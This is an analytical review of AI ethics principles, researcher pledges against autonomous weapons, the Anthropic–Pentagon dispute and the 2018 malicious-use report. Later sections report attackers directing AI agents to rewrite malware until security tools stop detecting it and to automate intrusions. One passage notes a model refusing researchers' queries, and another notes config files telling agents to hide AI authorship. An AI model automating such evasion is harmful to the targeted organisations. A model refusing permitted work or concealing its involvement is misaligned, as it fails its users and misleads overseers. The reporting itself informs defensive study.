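Developers themselves give a more positive account. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025). They recruited 276 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums and social media. Of the 307 respondents who had experience developing AI, 68% said they always or often considered ethics principles in their work, and about 12% said they rarely or never did.

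The researchers did not mention ethics when recruiting, which should have reduced the number of people who joined because they already cared about it. Respondents could still exaggerate. One AI researcher admitted lying in papers' ethics statements and reusing the same two sentences to say there was no risk.

Answers to more specific questions were also less impressive. Of 34 requirements analysts in the survey, who write down what a system must do, 19 said they always or often included ethics principles in their requirements documents, and 10 thought ethics requirements hindered their projects. Among 60 managers, 36 said their company trained employees in AI ethics and 31 said it regularly audited its systems.

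People who knew the principles better also reported considering them more often. This doesn't show that teaching principles changes practice, because careful developers may be more likely to read them. Job role accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well people knew the principles, but about 16% of the variation in how often they considered them. This suggests that what an employer expects of a tester or a manager matters as well as what that person has read.

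Files that developers write for their own use avoid some of the problems of self-reporting. Many developers now use configuration files to give standing instructions to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to compare the files with Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples of the results by hand. They found at least one statement matching a principle in 39.4% of the files.

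This figure is higher than the interviews would suggest, but most of the statements protect the developers. The most common accountability instruction is to ask a human before going ahead, and the most common privacy instruction is to keep passwords and other secrets from leaking. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be ordinary good engineering, and the files sometimes include reasons unrelated to ethics. One file blocks a command that discards changes because it had "caused work loss multiple times". Nobody has tested whether the agents follow these instructions.

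Concern for outsiders was rare, with only 0.6% of the files touching on human, social and environmental wellbeing. Of the 68 such files examined closely, 22% contained instructions on preventing harm to society. Together, these figures suggest that about one file in a thousand has such an instruction. Some developers even used the files to forbid the agent from leaving any sign that AI had helped write the code.

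### Missing comparison groups and missing misuse

Many studies now address these questions, but they offer weak evidence about cause and effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, published up to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and that work on responsible AI had become more professional, but that training and support from employers were still lacking. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Of the studies reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

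None of the studies described above had a control group of companies. De Laat looked only at companies that had made a commitment, and Ali and colleagues talked to people who worked on ethics. If companies without published principles audit their models for misuse as often as companies with them, the principles may have achieved nothing. If companies with principles audit more often, that might only reflect which companies choose to adopt principles, as with individuals who sign a pledge. A better study would follow similar companies from before some of them adopted principles until several years afterwards.

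The studies also provide little evidence about malicious use. A team can remove bias from its training data, encrypt its data and explain each decision to its users, and still sell a voice-cloning tool to a fraudster. Baldwin and colleagues included the prevention of misuse in their survey, but only as part of a broad principle called harm prevention and beneficence, which also covers reliability and safety certification. A respondent who "often" considers ethics may therefore be thinking mainly of privacy, the principle developers knew best and applied most. One manager surveyed said that the company built what its clients asked for and that "we cannot control the end usage".

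Most of the respondents probably had little say over misuse. The tools they used most were Google's cloud AI services and models rented from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer who rents a model can add filters, but the company that runs it decides who may have an account and what the model will refuse to do. The effect of principles on misuse depends heavily on the few companies that make these decisions, and a survey of hundreds of ordinary development teams reveals little about those companies.

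### Vagueness, enforcement and ethics washing

Critics have offered several explanations for why principles might change so little. One is that they are too vague to guide a decision. For example, Australia's fairness principle covers unfair discrimination, yet none of the 93 files that Gao and colleagues examined under fairness mentioned discrimination or bias. The developers had written about translating menus and helping people with disabilities, which are worthwhile and do fall under the principle. But a principle that everyone can satisfy in a different way cannot settle an argument about whether to release a product.

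Another objection is that nobody enforces the principles. As de Laat notes, critics have compared AI with medicine, which has shared professional norms and ways of holding practitioners to account. AI developers had nothing comparable. Teams face consequences for missing deadlines and sales targets, so ethics easily becomes an extra. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* cites Thilo Hagendorff's 2020 review of guidelines for this point, and adds that there is little evidence that ethics frameworks have contributed to changes in the design of AI.

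The harshest criticism is that companies know all this and publish principles anyway. "Ethics washing" means trying to appear ethical out of self-interest while changing little in practice. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) summarises literature arguing that ethics helps a company's reputation while product plans and release dates determine what it does. Some critics add that companies hope to weaken or prevent regulation.

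De Laat thought the charge unfair to the three companies that had built tools. About ten of the companies on his list had also publicly called for government regulation, which counts against the claim that they adopted principles to avoid all regulation. However, they mostly wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk uses of AI, which would leave their other products alone, so they may still have wanted the rules to be mild.

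A company may also mean what it publishes and still fail to act on it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where a company's genuine review process loses influence over decisions as competition speeds up releases. A company that is only pretending needs outside pressure, but one with a sincere, powerless ethics team could help itself by letting that team delay a launch. The obstacles that Ali and colleagues describe look more like suppression than pretence. Frimpong's evidence is weaker. The paper uses public documents to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but all four had already had public controversies over ethics or safety, so the comparison can't show that competition caused the trouble.

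### What principles are still good for

Defenders of principles can accept much of this criticism and argue that the texts influence practice indirectly, for instance by giving people a shared vocabulary. There is some evidence for this. De Laat found that almost all of the 19 companies with their own principles used at least four of the same five headings, and that these headings matched five of the seven requirements the European Commission's expert group had set for trustworthy AI. A regulator and an engineer can at least discuss "transparency" without first agreeing that it matters. But the influence probably ran in both directions, since 12 members of the expert group came from companies. A shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement, as "fairness" does in the configuration files.

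Principles may also help staff hold their employers to account. McNamara and colleagues mention that a code gives employees a reason to decline unethical work. Google employees could not have relied on the company's AI principles when they protested over Project Maven, because the principles came later. In 2019, though, Google scrapped an AI ethics board after employees protested, and their petition argued that one member's views ran counter to the company's stated values. The staff won, but a protest against a profitable product might have met more resistance than one over who should sit on a board. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed took risks when they argued for ethics inside their companies, and the researchers recommend regulation partly to protect such workers.

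The third argument is that legislators borrow from principles. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cites the expert group's nonbinding 2019 guidelines and lists their seven principles. A preamble does not create duties by itself, but several of the group's themes, including human oversight and transparency, also appear in the Act's binding rules for high-risk systems, which are backed by fines. We can't credit the principles with all of this, since legislators could have arrived at human oversight without them.

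Laws may in turn teach developers the principles. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, knowing the EU AI Act was the factor most strongly associated with knowing the principles, although people who follow one subject may simply follow the other. About two thirds of respondents expected regulation to have a positive effect on technology in their field, and about 10% expected a negative one. If Baum is right that rules work best among people who already find them reasonable, this support is a fairly good start for a law, though people who approve of regulation in a survey may not comply with it.

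## Did the pledges against autonomous weapons hold?

General principles seldom forced a company to turn down work, and it was hard to catch anyone breaking them. The pledges against lethal autonomous weapons were more specific, and these weapons are the one military use of AI that researchers tried to rule out by name.

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it can attack whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from a Turkish broadcaster, notes that the operator may not know whom it will hit, or when or where. A drone that a soldier steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense, even if AI software helped the soldier find the target. A company can therefore sell an army a lot of AI without breaking a pledge against autonomous weapons.

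### From a campaign to a pledge

In early 2013 a coalition of civil-society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek an international ban on autonomous weapons. Late that year, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons. Belfield gives AI researchers some of the credit for this. They helped persuade arms-control groups to take up the issue, talked privately to diplomats, and promoted videos such as *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students and politicians.

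In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its signatories thought such weapons were years, not decades, away. They expected the weapons to be cheap to mass-produce and to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They also argued that most AI researchers did not want to build them, just as most chemists did not want to build chemical weapons. By the time Belfield was writing, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed. The letter asked governments to act and committed its signatories to nothing, but it helped keep the subject on the diplomatic agenda. The 2017 Asilomar principle against an arms race was even milder.

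A boycott in April 2018 was more demanding. KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea, had opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Fifty researchers from other countries announced they would stop collaborating with any part of KAIST until its president promised the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Within days the president said KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott.

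The boycott succeeded quickly, which suggests that a university that depends on foreign co-authors and visitors is easy to pressure. But KAIST kept the centre and the partner, and said it had never planned to do what the researchers feared. If that was true, the boycott produced a public assurance but did not change the centre's research. The boycotters had no right to inspect the centre to check.

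In July 2018, at a large AI conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge whose signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". They called for international rules and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. In the institute's published text, they noted that these were absent and pledged that they themselves would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

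The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries among the signatories, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. They included Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Many of the named organisations, such as University College London and the Swedish AI Society, had no weapons business to give up. ClearPath Robotics was a more meaningful signatory because it made robots that could have been armed.

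The words "nor support" make the pledge broad, because they could cover a company that sells a component to a weapons maker. But the pledge doesn't define human control, has no complaints procedure, and doesn't require signatories to report on their work. It has no end date, so it formally still holds, but it is very hard to tell whether it has changed how anyone works.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons clause

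The Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects, and it hired Google to help. Google did not announce the work, and most of its employees learned of it from the press in March 2018. The company told them that the software only flagged images for a person to review and was not for offensive use.

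The roughly 3,000 employees who signed the April letter did not think this was good enough. Analysts could use the same images to choose whom to attack, and Google could not control how the software was used after handing it over. The employees asked the company to leave the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people reportedly resigned.

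On 1 June, Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. In October, Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, and said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

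Google's clause covered all weapons, so it was wider than the Stockholm pledge, but it was narrower than the policy the employees had wanted. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on things like cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The clause might not have excluded even Project Maven, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software for sorting video is to save analysts' time.

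Still, the employees had persuaded Google to change its practice and adopt a written rule. The rule lasted six years and eight months, but Google loosened its practice sooner. In December 2022 the Pentagon picked Google as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Project Maven continued without Google. In 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis company that had always been willing to work for armies, won a contract worth up to $480 million to supply the project's main software. The protest changed Google's conduct for a while, but there is little sign that it reduced the military's capabilities.

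### Belfield's explanation

Belfield, writing when the Google campaign still looked like a clear victory, explained it with two bodies of theory. According to the first, on epistemic communities, experts are most persuasive when an issue is uncertain and prominent, when they can reach the people in charge, and when the dispute is about measurable technical systems. It also helps if policy is at an early stage and the experts are more united than their opponents. He thought AI researchers met nearly all of these conditions. Their weak point was data, because nobody could count the victims of autonomous weapons that armies had not yet used.

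The second is about bargaining between workers and managers, where each side's power comes from its ability to harm the other. Google was vulnerable because it relied on the public to use its services, whereas Palantir relied on a few large clients. Google's products also needed constant maintenance by skilled people, so managers could not wait out a dispute. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly. Protests did not always work even in 2018. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters around that time about their companies' work for US immigration and border agencies, and the arguments were still going on when Belfield wrote.

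In an appendix, he added a third idea, veto players, which are groups that must consent before things can change. He described the use of AI in weapons as a game between the government, company managers and employees. Managers and the government had apparently thought they were the only players. As long as a significant group of employees refused, few prominent US laboratories would work on autonomous weapons.

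He warned, however, that supporters of companies working with armies might become more united than opponents, and that the Pentagon's ethics principles might reconcile the two sides. Two Google employees had noticed another weakness in August 2018, when they discovered that the company was building a censored search engine for China. They complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

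In 2018 Google met most of Belfield's favourable conditions at once, so the case can't show which mattered. Later events are more informative because some conditions lasted longer than others.

### OpenAI and Google change their rules

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company rewrote the policy and left the phrase out, as Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept. The new version still barred customers from developing or using weapons. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer and more general rules, and that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency. Critics answered that an army can use a language model to plan supplies, or to summarise intelligence about the people it intends to attack, without the model counting as a weapon.

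In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company, to improve systems that protect against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Even read strictly, the Stockholm pledge might allow software that shoots down unmanned drones, since it is not aimed at people, but OpenAI's earlier ban on military uses would have excluded it.

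Google went further in February 2025, when it removed its whole list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with the same values should work together to protect people and support national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

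When Google replaced all its limits on weapons with a general commitment to international law, Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned against autonomous weapons from the start, said that a voluntary promise was no substitute for a law if the company could withdraw it. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead Google's AI ethics team, said that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. The companies had a serious argument that a boycott by the best laboratories might mainly weaken democracies if they have to defend themselves against armies that use AI. This is a good reason to allow some military work, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop every limit.

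Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge. The blog post did not strictly contradict it, because a person can help a company build human-controlled weapons and still refuse to build autonomous ones. But Google no longer had any rule of its own against building either kind.

Belfield's conditions help explain why nobody prevented this. AI specialists were still scarce and very well paid, so scarcity alone did not protect the clause. Some employees also still objected to military work. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The 3,000 people who signed the Maven letter were a slightly smaller share of Google's workforce, which was then about 85,000. The main difference was how managers responded. This time they did not end the contracts, and in April 2024 Google fired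 about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

Managers may have been more willing to refuse because the company had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which made employees' threats to leave less worrying. Its rivals also had military contracts. Reis's finding that AI workers have become less willing to resist their employers fits this explanation, though workers who have just seen colleagues laid off may object as much as before but keep quiet. AI company employees organised again in 2026, but to ask for slower AI development.

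### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first signed a contract with the Department of Defense in 2024. When it renewed the contract in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, it barred the department from using Claude to create fully autonomous lethal weapons or systems for the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War), ordered it to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.

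On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept this wording. Amodei refused on the 26th. These dates come from a later court opinion, as summarised by the small news blog Bot Mutiny in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

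Anthropic refused because Claude was not ready for such uses, according to *What the Anthropic Lawsuit Means for the Future of AI in Warfare*. The 2018 Stockholm pledge, by contrast, made a moral claim. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable. Anyone bound by the pledge would have had to refuse that work. Anthropic's limit was therefore a judgement about present technology, which it could withdraw when its models improved.

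The department rejected the idea that a private contractor should set limits on a military operation. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that weapons developers were part of its supply chain, so a model they could not use was a supply chain risk. In his interview in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published on a partisan site, he complained that Anthropic forbade "battlefield management" and "weapons development", restrictions much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account.

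The department's position responds to a real problem, since a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it won't refuse in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. But the department could have dealt with this by buying from another company. The label went further by also letting the department stop its contractors from using Claude on its work. Hegseth had initially announced an even wider ban, on any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. "Any lawful use" would not have ruled out autonomous weapons, since no treaty specifically bans them.

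Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that one designation was invalid and that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Her ruling did not require the department to buy Claude, and the department continued to phase the model out.

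The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The results differ partly because the laws do. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". So the Washington majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. The judges also disagreed about motive. The majority thought the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public statements.

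The majority pointed to one agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the court found it reasonable to fear that lives would be lost if the model refused during an operation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is more sceptical. Its *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later fixed the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

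Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In late November, the Washington designation was still in force and Lin's order still blocked the other designation.

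Anthropic's two limits have remained written rules since 2025 and have apparently held in practice. Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for the things Anthropic refused to do. The limits still allowed much other military work, and the department used Claude to support operations in its war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. The company says that refusing lost it billions of dollars in business, but it also raised $81.3 billion when it joined the stock market on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same decision.

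The refusal probably did not restrain the department itself, which had another supplier almost at once. OpenAI rushed to sign its own deal within hours of the start of the Iran war, without the constraints Anthropic had wanted, according to the Wikipedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

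Belfield's veto-player account has a gap because it treats managers as one player whose consent the government needs. That would be true if all the AI companies acted together, but a government that can choose between several companies needs only one to agree. In 2018 employees and managers were on opposite sides, and the employees won. In 2026 Anthropic's management refused, which should have been a stronger position, but the military could still turn to other companies.

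### The United Nations talks

The signatories of the 2018 pledge wanted a law because it could bind all suppliers at once. The CCW's member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding. Most of the states at the conference wanted binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia were opposed, as was Israel, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026).

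Early on 21 November the 128 member states reached a compromise that gave the experts two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The states agreed to "develop" the instrument because some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

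The delay matters because armies are already using these weapons. The Red Cross says it is seeing more of them in combat. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. Nobody has a reliable count, because public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. Belfield expected a lack of data to weaken the campaign, and the data are still partly missing.

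Belfield also thought in 2020 that the campaign's prospects resembled those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. Those campaigns won treaties in 1997 and 2008, after sympathetic governments left the consensus talks and negotiated among themselves. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so there may be enough support to negotiate a treaty this way again. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not stop an American AI company from supplying its own government.

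## What did the 2018 report on malicious use ask for, and was it right?

The campaigns against autonomous weapons were mainly about armies. On 19 and 20 February 2017, six weeks after the Asilomar conference, a smaller group met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI more generally. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired the workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Brundage and colleagues list 36 participants, including researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and people who worked on computer security, drones, law or biological risks.

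On the first day the participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. The chairs turned the notes into a draft and sent it to the participants and other experts. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 21 February 2018. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*.

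The report covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which takes its forecasts to early 2023. The University of Cambridge's publicity piece, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, used a looser time frame, warning of malicious use "in the coming decade".

### Why AI would change attacks

The report's argument starts from a few properties of AI systems. They can be efficient, doing a task more quickly or cheaply than a person, and scalable, doing many more of the same task when computers or copies are added. They can also outperform people at some tasks, spread quickly once published, and let an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. Brundage and colleagues concluded that AI would change attacks in three ways. Existing attacks would become cheaper, so more people would carry them out against more targets. New attacks would become possible, such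 as imitating a particular person's voice or steering a swarm of drones too large for human pilots. Typical attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

The report's main example was phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving away money or information by posing as someone they trust. Spear phishing is tailored to one person. It works better, but somebody has to choose a victim, find out who the victim's friends and colleagues are, and write a message that one of them might send.

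An example with invented numbers shows why automation matters. Suppose a criminal sends a million identical emails in a week and one recipient in 100,000 falls for them. He gets ten victims. If he instead spends an hour on each personal message, he can send 40 in a working week, and even if one in ten succeeds, he gets only four. If software does that hour's work for ten cents, he can send 10,000 personal messages for $1,000 and, at the same success rate, get 1,000 victims.

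Automation also changes who is worth attacking. If an hour of the criminal's time is worth $30, each spear-phishing victim costs him $300, so he will ignore anyone he expects to steal less from. At ten cents a message, each victim costs him $1, and almost everybody with a bank account becomes worth attacking. Automation also lets him target people whose language he doesn't speak.

This calculation is weak because it assumes a constant success rate. People become more suspicious as fake messages multiply, and email companies can use AI too. Brundage and colleagues noted that Google's spam filter is strong partly because it learns from so many users. They did have some evidence that the attack could work. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a program that read people's Twitter posts and sent them tailored messages, and many recipients clicked on the links.

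Brundage and colleagues applied the argument to three domains and illustrated each with short stories. In the digital domain, criminals use machine learning to find software flaws and infect hundreds of millions of devices with ransomware, which locks a device until its owner pays. In the physical domain, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, which mixes with a ministry's own robots until it recognises the finance minister. In the political domain, police stop a man because a prediction system has flagged his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs for a protest.

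"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" did not conclude whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. It predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. It also predicted that big companies and governments would get good defences first, leaving individuals, small firms and poorer states exposed.

### What the authors asked for

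The authors made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
2. AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the people affected when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual use, such as computer security.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society, businesses and the public.

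The report's first two recommendations came from a worry at the workshop about a vicious circle. Officials who did not understand AI might write bad rules, and researchers who feared bad publicity and early regulation might avoid the subject, leaving officials no better informed.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was more specific about what to study next, naming four areas: learning from computer security, rethinking openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technical and policy solutions. The third area covered ethics teaching and protection for whistleblowers, and the fourth ranged from privacy tools to monitoring who owned large amounts of computing hardware.

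Two methods from computer security seemed especially useful. In red teaming, an organisation has its own staff or outside experts attack its systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the affected company first and publishes the details after the company has had time to fix it.

The report's ideas about openness were more controversial, because AI researchers routinely published their methods and often their code. Pre-publication risk assessment would mean asking what could happen if a new capability became widely available, and then deciding how much to publish. A laboratory can describe a result in general terms, outline the method, or release a trained model with instructions. The less it shares, the more skill both criminals and honest researchers need to reproduce the work.

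Under central access, a company would run the model on its own computers and let customers use it without giving them a copy. It could then forbid harmful uses and limit how fast anyone used the service. A limit of 100 messages an hour would hardly affect most customers, but the hypothetical campaign of 10,000 messages would take more than four days, unless the criminal opened more accounts. Attackers might still reconstruct the model by querying it systematically. Some workshop participants objected more fundamentally that the concentration of power in a few organisations was the biggest threat from AI.

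Most of these proposals were questions for further study, and the report said it was not making highly specific proposals. It is therefore hard to accuse anyone of ignoring them.

### Which forecasts came true?

The forecasts are also hard to score, because they came with few dates and no probabilities. The authors presented their scenarios as illustrations and said that some might not become possible within five years. In early 2018 they knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, but they cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months.

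Much of the public evidence comes from the companies that run the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is one of a series of reports that began in February 2024, six years after the forecast. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. The six-year gap is a poor measure of how long the predicted misuse took to appear, since criminals may have been using AI long before OpenAI began reporting on them.

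The prediction that AI would make existing attacks cheaper has held up best. OpenAI found attackers adding AI to what they already did, including an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. CyberScoop, which covers computer security, described using AI to improve established hacking methods as a long-running theme. The prediction about language was almost exactly right. In cases from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and "less obviously non-native" than traditional ones.

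This is stronger evidence that the 2018 report was right about the method than about the harm, because a company that closes a scammer's account usually can't tell how many people he would have cheated without AI. The 2026 international AI safety report does include scams and fraud among the malicious uses of AI.

The forecast may have given phishing too much weight, at least for hackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was preparing attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and 67.3% of the accounts did some form of this, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In a brief summary, Aesop Academy (2026) reports that AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6% over the period, while searching for accounts inside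 systems that the hackers had entered rose by 8.9%. The share of hackers whom Anthropic rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56%. Hackers may have become more dangerous, but the data include only those Anthropic caught, so the company may instead have become better at finding the dangerous ones.

### Automated hacking came late

Brundage and colleagues forecast hacking software that would choose targets, avoid detection and respond to what the victim did. The clearest early case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored. This was almost three years after the end of the five-year period their forecast covered. According to AI Magazine (2026), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out complex hacking tasks in several phases, whereas earlier attacks had relied heavily on human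 direction.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. People still chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. One criminal group used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

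Some details of the 2018 forecast closely matched later events. Brundage and colleagues noted that a public service tested suspicious files against more than 60 security tools, so an attacker could use AI to produce many versions of a malicious program and keep whichever one went undetected. By 2026 a Russian espionage group had AI agents that checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic reported the operation, and Microsoft had separately described part of it, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July.

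Automated searches for software flaws have also arrived. A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, including two undergraduates, ran a system that took apart the software in network equipment, guessed where the flaws were and tested attacks on laboratory copies. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, all previously unknown. The group targeted about 50 organisations, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of devices in the 2018 report's ransomware story.

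Anthropic concludes from such cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Hunan case only weakly supports this, because the two students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A better example is a French-speaking activist who, apparently alone, attacked European political parties and media and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. But the activist also built a custom scanning tool, so this was not a beginner's work either.

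### Cheap propaganda, small audiences

The report's political forecasts included automated propaganda aimed at individual voters in swing districts. Anthropic found something close to this in Malaysia, where a platform linked to an Istanbul company combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. In another case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, often rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers.

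Neither operation seems to have persuaded many people. Anthropic put both in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads, because it found no sign that they had reached real communities. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, but it could broadcast its material on the radio every day. AI had made propaganda much cheaper to write, but the operators still needed an audience. Brundage and colleagues had said it was unclear how far political bots shaped public opinion.

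They also expected authoritarian governments to use AI for surveillance. Anthropic's cases include systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

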